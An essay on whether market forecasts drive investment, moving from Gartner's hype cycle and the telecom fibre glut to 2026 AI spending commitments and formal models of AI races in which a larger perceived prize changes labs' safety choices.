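In 2016, Gartner placed general AI, which it called "general purpose machine intelligence", at the trigger on its chart for emerging technologies and expected it to take more than ten years to reach the plateau, according to The Digital Speaker's *Why the 2016 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies is all about Data* (2016). Those ten years ended in the summer of 2026. If the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell count as general-purpose intelligence, the forecast was too slow, since their sales were running at well over $100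 billion a year by that autumn. If the term means a machine that can do everything a person can, the forecast was probably right. Gartner (2025) still included artificial general intelligence among its emerging technologies.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, moved faster. In 2023 Gartner placed it at the peak and estimated that it would reach the plateau in two to five years. Gartner placed it just past the peak in 2024 and in the trough in 2025. Gartner's summary of the 2025 AI chart describes attention shifting from generative AI to more basic needs, such as usable data and tools for managing models, while investment remained strong.

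The 2025 placement has some support as a description of how managers felt. Gartner reported that fewer than 30% of AI leaders at companies thought their chief executives were happy with the returns. Most executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on productivity.

The hype cycle's trough describes AI adoption badly. In the surveys that Bajarin reviewed, 39% of companies had AI in production in 2025, which is above the 30% at which Linden and Fenn started the plateau and far above the 5% they associated with the trough. The surveys also covered other kinds of AI, but it is hard to believe that generative AI alone was below 5%. The trough describes sales even worse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is likely to grow nearly fivefold from 2025 to 2026, so the trough did not mean weak demand.

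Large companies may have been disappointed with their own projects while programmers and individual users kept buying more. A single dot on the hype cycle curve can't represent both groups. Linden and Fenn noticed this problem with speech recognition, which they thought was further along in call centres than on office computers.

Gartner (2026) does not give a position for generative AI or general AI in its public account of the 2026 AI chart. It finds that 17% of organizations have deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expect to within two years. It also predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. This is a better forecast than a position on the curve because it includes a number and a date, but it will still be hard to check because companies rarely announce that they have canceled a project.

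### The chart as a warning

The best defence of the hype cycle is that Gartner meant it as advice. Linden and Fenn told businesses not to buy a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore one just because it has disappointed people. For choosing between technologies, they also recommended other methods that rate the options against each other. On this view, the chart is useful if it stops a company from spending its budget on something that doesn't work yet, whether or not news coverage of tidal power follows the curve.

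That's a fair reply to anyone who treats the curve as a law of nature, and the advice is probably good for many buyers. Early products are often expensive and hard to use, and a company that waits can learn from others' mistakes. But Gartner also publishes expected years to maturity, which are forecasts. The advice can also fail. A company that waits for the trough before looking at a fast-track technology will be late, and neither warning helps a manager work out which kind of technology they are looking at.

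Testing the hype cycle's advice about when to adopt a technology requires a different method from testing the curve. Researchers would have to compare similar companies that bought the same technology at different phases and see which did better. They would also need to include technologies that later failed, because leaving them out would make early adopters look wiser than they were.

### How Gartner makes and defends its claims

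Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, studied Gartner's influence on buyers by watching its analysts and their clients at work. They call firms like Gartner "promissory organizations", intermediaries that routinely produce many claims about the future. These firms make their own predictions and judge the promises of companies that sell technology.

Pollock and Williams describe an English local council that was choosing software to manage its dealings with the public. One of them spent almost a year with the council. It favoured a young company, which they call NewVendor, but nobody at the council had heard of it before the search, so an IT manager asked Gartner for a rating. Gartner's British analyst didn't know the company, and neither did two American colleagues who each advised clients on this kind of software. The analyst wrote back that the proposal was not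 necessarily in the council's best interests.

NewVendor replied that its product didn't fit Gartner's existing category. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and advised the council not to read too much into its obscurity. By then some members of the team had turned against NewVendor, and the council soon dropped it. The category seems to have mattered more than any prediction, because it determined which suppliers the analysts knew about. Pollock and Williams think categories have the most lasting influence of any Gartner product, because people stop noticing them.

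Gartner puts a lot of work into some of its claims. Its "Magic Quadrant" ranks suppliers on "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". The researchers watched an analyst collect opinions for it at a conference. He told an IT manager that another customer of the manager's supplier was £2 million over budget before installation had begun. The manager answered that this customer had always written its own software and had underestimated the job. Conversations like this let clients challenge a judgment before it is published. An analyst also described internal reviews by up to 17 colleagues.

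Reviewers can catch a weak argument, but they can't know whether a forecast will prove right, and a forecast can pass all of these checks without anyone later comparing it with what happened. Suppliers also had trouble getting a judgment changed. One supplier's employee claimed to have refuted every sentence of an analyst's assessment, and believed this had only made the analyst more hostile. This is only the employee's side of the dispute, but the supplier had an obvious interest in staying on good terms with the analyst.

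Analysts take much less care with other predictions. At a conference, a Gartner analyst went through his old slides and asked an audience of more than 200 people for a show of hands on each. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few people thought this had happened even ten years later. He had also expected Western Governors University, an online university, to have a dramatic effect on higher education, and the audience laughed at the name. The university has since grown to well over 100,000 students, so he may have been early rather than wrong. The failed predictions didn't seem to hurt his standing. If that is typical, analysts have little reason to be cautious about distant forecasts.

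### Forecasts that help themselves come true

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people act on it in ways that make it more accurate. The standard example is Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that computer chips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate. As Pollock and Williams recount, the sociologist Harro van Lente argued that chip companies believed the prediction and kept funding the research that made it true.

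A market forecast could work in the same way. Suppose an analyst predicts that a new kind of software will be a $10 billion market in five years. In response, suppliers hire more engineers, investors fund new companies, and managers budget for trials of the products. If this spending improves the software enough, customers may buy $10 billion of it. The forecast would then be scored as perfectly accurate, even though customers would have bought only $4 billion if it had not been published.

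Belief alone does not make a prediction come true, as AT&T found with its picture telephones. Moore's law was also physically achievable for several decades. Pollock and Williams object to the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason. The idea suggests that any prediction will come true if enough trusted people repeat it, and it ignores the prediction's content and the work that goes into making it credible.

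Forecasts can also make themselves less accurate. Pollock and Williams use the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's distinction between theories that make the world more like their description and theories that make it less so. If a forecast of high prices for AI computing persuades many companies to build data centres, the extra supply may push prices down. Similarly, if the hype cycle worked perfectly as a warning, buyers would heed it and the peak it predicts would never form, so the prediction would be wrong.

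None of this shows how large the effects are. Pollock and Williams describe three episodes, involving a software category, some conference predictions and the Magic Quadrant, and none tests the influence of the hype cycle itself. Gartner analysts have said that American banks spent their innovation budgets partly based on the charts, but analysts have an interest in seeming influential. Pollock and Williams also chose their cases partly by luck and according to where they could get access, and they often felt that important decisions were being made elsewhere.

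The council might have rejected NewVendor anyway, since some of its staff were already nervous about an unknown company. To measure the effect of Gartner's letter, researchers would need to compare many similar purchases, some with a Gartner opinion and some without, where the supplier's quality did not influence which purchases got one.

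## Whether market projections move investment

The best evidence that an exaggerated projection can attract investment comes from the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when a false figure for internet growth helped companies justify laying far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Studies of share prices and shipping also suggest that investors and managers overreact to growth. The link is harder to establish for AI. Companies have committed trillions of dollars, but much of the spending came before the largest market projections were published, and a lot of it has met real demand.

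### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 a US Commerce Department white paper repeated an estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The department attributed the figure to UUNet, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom, according to Odlyzko (2010), a mathematician who measured internet traffic at AT&T during the boom.

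In another message to the same mailing list, Odlyzko explains that UUNet's executives usually meant the capacity of their own network, while the press and the public thought they meant the traffic of the whole internet. At a conference in 1998, a UUNet executive answered a question about traffic with a figure for capacity, and neither he nor the questioner seems to have noticed. But by September 2000, UUNet's chief operating officer was making the claim about internet usage in general.

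The true growth rate of internet traffic was already available in 1998, when Coffman and Odlyzko's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* put it at about 100% a year. Traffic had doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and people kept quoting that rate after it stopped being true.

Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that six years of such doubling, starting at the end of 1994, would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times. By the end of 2000, each of the world's 500 million or so users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive 28,000 bits a second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day. The claim was inflated as well as mistaken, because the evidence against it was public.

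Many people in the industry knew the claim about traffic growth was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed during the boom, and posted their answers as *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Newcomers at small companies had tended to accept the claim, partly because their own traffic sometimes did surge. Veterans at large carriers could tell it was false from the traffic they exchanged with UUNet, but kept quiet. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at the carrier Genuity feared that a lower figure would make the company look as if it was losing customers.

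Others found the claim useful. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded the managers of AT&T's internet service that internet traffic was doubling each year, not growing tenfold as they had been telling customers. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so its market share was doubling. But many people in the room seemed disappointed, apparently because the story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from the rest of the company. Other engineers recalled that nobody looked closely at expansion plans when everyone believed the internet was growing extremely fast.

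These recollections come closest to direct evidence that a false growth figure moved investment, because they describe how people used it to win budgets. But they date from about ten years after the events, and Odlyzko doesn't say how much money was involved.

### Five times the fibre

Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* compares what US companies built with what customers used. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the companies increased their long-distance fibre mileage fivefold, and equipment that sends many colours of light down one fibre raised each fibre's potential capacity about a hundredfold. Total potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

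The fourfold figure is well below the roughly sixteenfold growth in internet traffic over the same period because the internet was only a small part of the network in 1997. The table applies the growth rates that Coffman and Odlyzko estimated at the time.

| Part of the US long-distance network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
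| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and similar data services | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days instead, its figure in the table would have reached about 250,000, and even 500 times the capacity would have been far too little. This explains why sober people could expect a shortage despite the building plans. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that the doubling claim proved fibre supply could not meet demand. Jack Grubman, a leading telecoms analyst, called companies with bandwidth to sell "good values at any price".

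The builders were less foolish than the comparison of 500 with four suggests. If each fibre's capacity had stayed at its 1997 level, five times the mileage would have roughly matched four times the demand. Much of the glut arose because engineers improved the equipment faster than the building plans allowed for. A correct traffic forecast would have helped, but companies would also have had to predict how their own technology would improve.

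Prices then collapsed. A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography cited by the Richmond Fed. Carriers said the glut was temporary and that only "lit" fibre, with working equipment at both ends, should count as supply, Deseret News reported. But TeleGeography later estimated that only a tenth of fibres carried traffic and that companies had lit only a tenth of the channels in those, or about 1% of the cables' potential capacity, according to Laser Focus World. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* cites an estimate that telecom companies lost $2 trillion of market value.

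Odlyzko is sure that the growth claim helped inflate the shares of optical-network companies, and thinks it may have inflated technology shares more widely. The boom had other causes too. Congress had opened the phone market to new competitors in 1996, borrowing was cheap, and WorldCom was falsifying its accounts. It is unclear how much fibre the companies would have laid if everyone had used the correct growth rate, since even 100% a year was faster than the growth of any other communications service. The false figure plausibly made an already large boom much larger.

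The boom is also a good test of whether forecasts can be self-fulfilling, because Grubman had argued that new capacity creates its own demand. Switzerland's academic network tripled the capacity of its link to the United States at the end of 1998 and more than quadrupled it in 2000. After each expansion, traffic soon returned to its usual growth rate of about 88% a year.

### Names, growth forecasts and ships

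During the same boom, companies could raise their share price by changing their name. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than the market would explain. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online, and it didn't fade in the months that followed. The study ended before the crash, so its description of the gain as "permanent" applies only to the boom. A later study by Cooper, Rau and other colleagues found gains of about 64% over sixty days for companies that dropped their dot-com names after the crash.

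Investors did something similar with blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. In December 2017 a small drinks company, Long Island Iced Tea, renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day. Nasdaq delisted them the next year. *I Am a Blockchain Too* (Cahill, Baur, Liu and Yang, 2020) examined about 700 company announcements involving blockchain around the world and found that share prices rose by an average of about 5% on the day. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng and colleagues, 2019) found that the early gains reversed within a month for US companies with only vague plans.

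A higher share price makes it cheaper for a company to raise money for investment by selling shares, but the company may not sell any. Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005) provide more direct evidence from mutual funds that changed their names to match a fashionable style of investing. These funds took in about 28% more money over the following year than similar funds did, although their performance did not improve. The new names moved capital, but only from one fund to another.

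Names contain no forecast, so these studies show only that investors respond to weak signals of growth. Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer tested forecasts directly in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019). For each year from 1981 to 2015, they sorted US shares by analysts' forecasts of long-run profit growth. The tenth with the highest forecasts returned about 3% on average over the next year, compared with about 15% for the tenth with the lowest. Investors had apparently paid too much for the expected growth. The same pattern could appear if analysts and investors were both reacting to companies' recent success, without either influencing the other.

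*Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) is the most useful study of the link between expectations and spending. It uses a quarterly survey of US finance chiefs. Companies whose finance chiefs expected faster profit growth planned to invest more, and then did. These expectations were predictably too high after good years. Expectations therefore seem to matter for investment even when they are mistaken, but these were managers' private views of their own companies, not figures from a market report.

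Even a manager with a sound forecast of demand can build too much by ignoring what rivals are building. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied more than thirty years of the market for dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as grain and ore. When shipping rates were high, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered new ones, then earned poor returns. The paper explains this with a model in which owners expect strong demand to last longer than it does and partly overlook their competitors' orders. New ships take two or three years to arrive, so owners find out about the glut too late. In 2008, the main index of dry bulk rates fell by more than 90% in seven months.

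The big market delusion that Cornell and Damodaran describe can occur without any inflated projection. Suppose customers will need ten new data centres, and five companies each plan to build four because each expects the other four to build only six in total. They will build twenty, even if each company forecast total demand perfectly. Like ships, data centres take years to build, and many buyers order them at once. One difference is that AI companies announce their plans publicly, which should make rivals' expansion harder to overlook.

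### What companies have committed to AI

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes buildings, equipment, energy and leases of up to thirty years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Alphabet and Meta now spend more on operations and investment than their businesses bring in (negative free cash flow).

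AI companies have also turned to the stock market. SpaceX set out to raise $75 billion in June 2026, and EMARKETER's *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants* (2026) describes the sale as larger than all US public offerings of the previous two years combined. The old record, set by the oil company Saudi Aramco, was $26 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May, according to *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026), and sold shares to the public in November. In ABC News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026), Morningstar analyst Michael Field said the companies were selling shares because they were using up cash to win the AI race and, with interest rates rising, shares were the cheapest way to get more.

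SpaceX published its $28.5 trillion market estimate just before this record sale. But buyers could also consider the company's launch business, its satellite customers and Elon Musk's reputation, and there is no otherwise identical company with a smaller estimate for comparison. The sale therefore provides almost no evidence of how much the estimate itself influenced buyers.

### How a projection becomes an obligation

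A forecast becomes a commitment when someone signs a contract that makes sense only if the forecast is roughly right. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. That is around $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's total annualised revenue at the end of November 2026. The company could have expected to pay only if it assumed that its revenue would grow a great deal.

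Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes Anthropic's commitments in a draft prospectus seen by the *Wall Street Journal*. The company had signed about $450 billion of cloud contracts lasting seven to ten years, including $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Most of the contracts cannot be cancelled, and Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. It had also agreed to lease more than $160 billion of Google's chips and was negotiating further deals of up to $150 billion. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion.

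For example, an AI company might expect revenue of $100 billion in 2030 and sign a contract for $40 billion of computing a year. If revenue turns out to be $50 billion, computing takes 80% of it instead of 40%, leaving $10 billion for staff, research and everything else. The company can't shrink the contract to fit its sales. The cloud provider may have borrowed money to build the data centre, using the contract to reassure its lenders. If the AI company stops paying, the provider still has to repay the loan, whether or not anyone still believes the original forecast.

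Long contracts also fix prices. Anyone who signed a ten-year lease for the Los Angeles to New York link in 2000 would have been paying nine times the going rate two years later. Odlyzko argued that when traffic doubles every year, a 25-year contract for capacity is useful for only about three years, because by then the buyer needs almost ten times as much and has little reason to keep the old line. AI companies face a similar risk if chip rents keep falling.

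The obligations are less rigid than they appear from the headline totals. Parekh notes that Anthropic can exit one $45 billion deal in certain circumstances, and that at least 47 large US data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned construction credible. Developers who can't get power or permits will not spend the money, however large the projected market.

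### Two bad days for AI shares

On 8 October and 4 December 2026, technology shares fell after newspapers reported disappointing revenue at OpenAI. Economists use event studies to measure reactions like these. They estimate how a share would normally have moved, given how the market moved that day, and treat the remainder as the effect of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

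The table shows the actual returns. The October figures come from Wheatley (2026), *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, and the December figures come mainly from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*.

| | 8 October | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq | −1.25% | −2.4% |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | −7.8% |
| Oracle | −5.5% | −9.5% |
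| CoreWeave | −8% | −12.2% |
| Anthropic | Not yet listed | +4.1% |

CoreWeave rents AI computing to customers that include OpenAI. If its shares normally move twice as much as the S&P 500, they should have fallen by about 3% on 4 December, so their abnormal return was about −9%. This probably understates the effect, because falling AI shares dragged down the index. *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day.

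The method works well when only one thing happens, but the fall on 4 December had several possible causes. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes it to two reports, the second being that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its accounts. The day before, senators had also asked Nvidia's chief executive hostile questions about advanced chips that ended up in China. US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters expected them to add about 85,000 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). An investment director quoted in Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) said warnings about encryption had already unsettled the market that week.

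The share price of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, is much better evidence than a whole day's change in New York, because SoftBank was trading in Tokyo when the revenue report came out. Its shares were up 15% before the report and closed down 7%, a drop of about 19% within one session. Tokyo closed hours before the US jobs figures were released, and almost certainly before the Nvidia story too.

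News that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index could by itself explain the 4% rise in its shares. Inquisitr had reported the evening before that funds tracking the index would have to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Kiplinger, instead interpreted the rise as a sign that customers were switching from OpenAI rather than giving up on AI.

In October the timing was clearer, since share prices fell faster after the *Financial Times* published its story, but the news was more ambiguous. The newspaper put OpenAI's annualised revenue about $20 billion below earlier reports. The accounting difference described above may explain the entire gap. If so, investors sold shares even though demand for AI had not changed.

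The reports described current sales and, in December, a missed internal target. Neither contained a forecast of the future AI market. The falls show that investors care about revenue news and had built high expectations into the prices. They don't show where those expectations came from, or whether any company built fewer data centres as a result, a change that would take months to become visible.

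In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, 54% thought AI shares were in a bubble. A month later, a majority leaned toward the view that companies were investing too much, for the first time in about twenty years. Managers who held this view outnumbered those who thought companies were investing too little by 20 percentage points. The largest technology companies then planned to increase their capital spending by about 80%. Either these companies had better information than the fund managers, or the opinions of professional investors do little to restrain companies that can pay for much of their own building.

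### Demand, shortages and rivals

The simplest rival explanation is that companies are building for customers they already have. According to Parekh, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and had $4.6 billion in revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent nearly $9 billion and had $16.3 billion in revenue. Anthropic asked its cloud partners for more capacity than they would provide. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected Amazon to remain short of capacity even after spending $220 billion in the year.

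Shortages also raise spending, partly by raising chip prices. Tight supply may also lead buyers to order early or order more than they need, in case they can't get chips later, and those orders look like demand to the chipmaker.

Companies also fear falling behind. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. This argument holds only if the expected market is large, but it doesn't require a precise figure.

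The order of events suggests that published market figures were not a main cause of investment. Oracle and OpenAI agreed their $300 billion contract months before SpaceX or Anthropic gave a figure for the AI market. Capital spending also exceeded analysts' forecasts in 2024 and 2025. The AGI market reports gave even lower figures, and a company that relied on them would have built much less.

Current demand alone can't justify a ten-year contract. Somebody has to assume that customers will still be there, and paying enough, in the 2030s. The projections that matter most for AI investment are probably the private ones that AI companies show their suppliers and lenders, because large contracts depend on them directly. Market-size reports and estimates of total addressable market (TAM) may have more influence on small investors or on start-ups seeking funding, but that is a guess.

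### How to isolate a published figure

None of the evidence above separates the effect of a published AI market figure from other influences on investment. The main difficulty is that forecasters and investors see the same news. When a new model impresses people, research firms raise their forecasts, and companies raise their budgets whether or not they read those forecasts.

Researchers could get around this with an experiment on people who make real investment decisions, such as venture capitalists or corporate budget managers. All participants would read the same descriptions of several AI start-ups. A randomly chosen half would also see one research firm's forecast for the AGI market in 2030, and the rest would see another firm's. Published forecasts differ widely enough that researchers could use real ones. Participants would then divide real money between the start-ups and a safer investment.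 Random assignment would let researchers attribute a difference in average investment between the groups to the forecasts.

Published figures can change business decisions, at least when managers have not been paying much attention to them. *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) used a Bank of Italy survey that gave recent inflation figures to a random group of companies and not to the others. The information changed what managers expected, and companies that expected higher inflation raised their prices, sought more credit and cut back on staff and capital. AI companies pay close attention to their own market, so market projections would probably affect them less.

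Another approach would use forecast changes unrelated to demand, which sometimes occur when a research firm redefines a market or misplaces a decimal point. Researchers could compare investment in the affected categories with investment in similar ones whose forecasts stayed the same, before and after the change. They would need many such cases, and they would have to check that the firm had not redefined the market because it was already growing. The comparison would also miss any effect on the largest AI companies, because there are too few of them for a statistical comparison.

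### What a bubble leaves behind

Overinvestment can still benefit society. The fibre that bankrupt carriers laid around 2000 later carried video streaming, video calls and cloud computing, according to TechFinitive. Businesses that bought long-distance capacity after the crash paid a fraction of the old price. Odlyzko saw some good in the growth claim because it persuaded many people that the old network-planning methods no longer worked, though he added that the true growth rate should have been enough to persuade them.

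Investors may also fund bolder ideas when markets are hot. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, followed about 12,000 US start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those funded when venture investing was booming were less likely to go public. But the ones that did were worth more on their first day of trading and held more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that when money is plentiful, investors fund riskier and more novel projects, not simply worse companies.

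This argument is weaker for AI than for fibre because chips lose their value faster than cable. Glass cable laid in 2000 still works, and new equipment at each end has made it far more useful. Technology companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and a chip that sits idle for three of them loses much of its value. The buildings, power lines and cooling systems last longer, so a later owner could use them for newer chips. A crash would also leave behind the research and the trained engineers.

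Most of the people who paid for the fibre did not benefit from it. WorldCom's shareholders lost everything, while streaming companies founded later got cheap bandwidth. The fairest comparison is with a world in which carriers laid the same cable more slowly, as customers needed it. That would have delayed some services by a few years and avoided most of the bankruptcies.

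## What race models predict when the prize looks larger

Formal models of AI races differ on whether a larger prize makes the race more dangerous, depending mainly on what the companies weigh the prize against. If the prize is all the companies would lose in a catastrophe, making it ten times as large multiplies both their potential gain and their potential loss by ten, so they go no faster. If they also face costs or losses of a fixed size, these matter less relative to a larger prize, so the companies speed up.

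According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race in which every side places enormous value on being first would probably leave less time to make AI safe and take resources away from safety research. That is plausible, but companies may already value being first so highly that a larger market forecast would change little.

### From patent races to AI races

Economists first studied races without safety risks. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modeled identical companies competing to make the same invention. Each company decides once how much to invest. Higher investment makes an early discovery more likely, and the first company to succeed takes the whole reward. A larger reward makes every company invest more, because the same improvement in its chances is worth more. Loury also found that each company invests more than would be best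 for society, since part of what it gains by investing more is a reward that a rival would otherwise have won.

In later economic models, companies can watch their rivals' progress and respond to it. In some of these models, companies that fall behind become discouraged, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). But in a patent race, going too fast wastes money at worst.

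Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added the possibility of disaster. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

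A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

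s = μ ÷ (e × n)

and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. If the formula gives a value above 1, the teams take full precautions. The table applies the paper's formulas for all three levels of information, with μ set to 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
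| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always increases the danger. More teams usually do too, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

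Surprisingly, the model predicts a more dangerous race when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that knows its closest rival is near cuts safety to stay ahead. Without this information, a team has neither reason to cut safety. This result may not be general, though. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which publishing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except when the race is very rivalrous and cutting safety almost guarantees a win.

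Armstrong and his colleagues gave success a fixed value of 1, so the size of the prize seems to be missing from their model. It is still there, inside the enmity. In terms of money or any other measure of value,

e = (own win − rival's win) ÷ (own win − disaster)

Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to a team, a rival's win leaves it with $50 billion, and a disaster leaves it with nothing. Enmity is then 0.5, and two teams that know nothing take full precautions. If a new forecast multiplies both amounts by ten, enmity stays at 0.5 and both teams still take full precautions. But if the forecast raises only the winner's amount, to $1,000 billion, enmity rises to 0.95 and the probability of disaster rises from zero to 47%.

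In this model, a projection of a huge market is therefore harmless if many sellers will share that market, but dangerous if it persuades teams that the winner will take nearly everything. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. It also suggests that a company might prefer a rival's win to a disaster, because being first may not be a very strong advantage and a disaster could damage an economy the company depends on.

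### A worked example with two labs

A simpler model shows the effect of the prize more directly. Two labs choose speeds s₁ and s₂. Lab 1 wins with probability s₁ ÷ (s₁ + s₂), so a lab that goes twice as fast as its rival wins two times out of three. The probability of catastrophe is h(s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2, where h measures how dangerous speed is. The winner receives a prize V unless there is a catastrophe, in which case each lab loses L, which could include its existing business, its owners' other wealth or their lives. Each unit of speed costs c.

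Lab 1's expected payoff is the chance of no catastrophe times the chance of winning times the prize, minus the expected loss and the cost of speed:

[1 − h(s₁ + s₂)/2] × V × s₁/(s₁ + s₂) − L × h(s₁ + s₂)/2 − c × s₁

Multiplying out the first term leaves V × s₁/(s₁ + s₂) − hV × s₁/2. A little more speed then has one benefit, a better chance of winning, worth V × s₂/(s₁ + s₂)² for each unit. It also has a constant cost of hV/2 + hL/2 + c for each unit. Lab 1 speeds up until the two are equal. Lab 2 faces the same problem, so both choose the same speed, s. The benefit simplifies to V/(4s), which gives

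s = V ÷ (2hV + 2hL + 4c)

At this speed, the probability of catastrophe is h × s. Without danger (h = 0), the formula becomes s = V ÷ 4c, and a tenfold larger prize makes both labs go ten times as fast, much as in a patent race. Danger changes this result because V also appears in the denominator. The next table sets h to 1 and c to 0.

| Prize V | L = 1 | L = 0 | L = V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
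| 10 | 45% | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 50% | 25% |

If the labs would lose only the prize in a catastrophe (L = 0), the probability of catastrophe is 50% regardless of the prize's size. If they would also suffer a fixed loss (L = 1), a larger prize raises the probability, but by less and less as the prize grows. A larger prize makes a lab keener to win but also more afraid of destroying the prize, and these two effects nearly cancel once the prize is much larger than the fixed loss.

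An inflated projection therefore adds the most risk when the true prize is modest compared with what the labs could lose. If the prize is really worth 1 and both labs believe it is worth 10, the probability of catastrophe rises from 25% to 45%. If it is really worth 10 and they believe it is worth 100, the same tenfold exaggeration raises the probability by only about 4 percentage points.

Suppose only Lab 1 believes the prize is 10, while Lab 2 believes it is 1, and each knows what the other thinks. Lab 1's condition becomes s₂/(s₁ + s₂)² = 0.55, and Lab 2's becomes s₁/(s₁ + s₂)² = 1. Adding them gives 1/(s₁ + s₂) = 1.55, so the combined speed is 0.645, with Lab 1 at 0.42 and Lab 2 at 0.23. The probability of catastrophe is 32%.

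Lab 2 would have chosen a speed of 0.25 against a rival that shared its doubts, so it slows down slightly when it faces an enthusiast. A lab could instead speed up because its rivals believe the hype, as people often assume, but that requires something this example lacks, such as a large penalty for finishing far behind.

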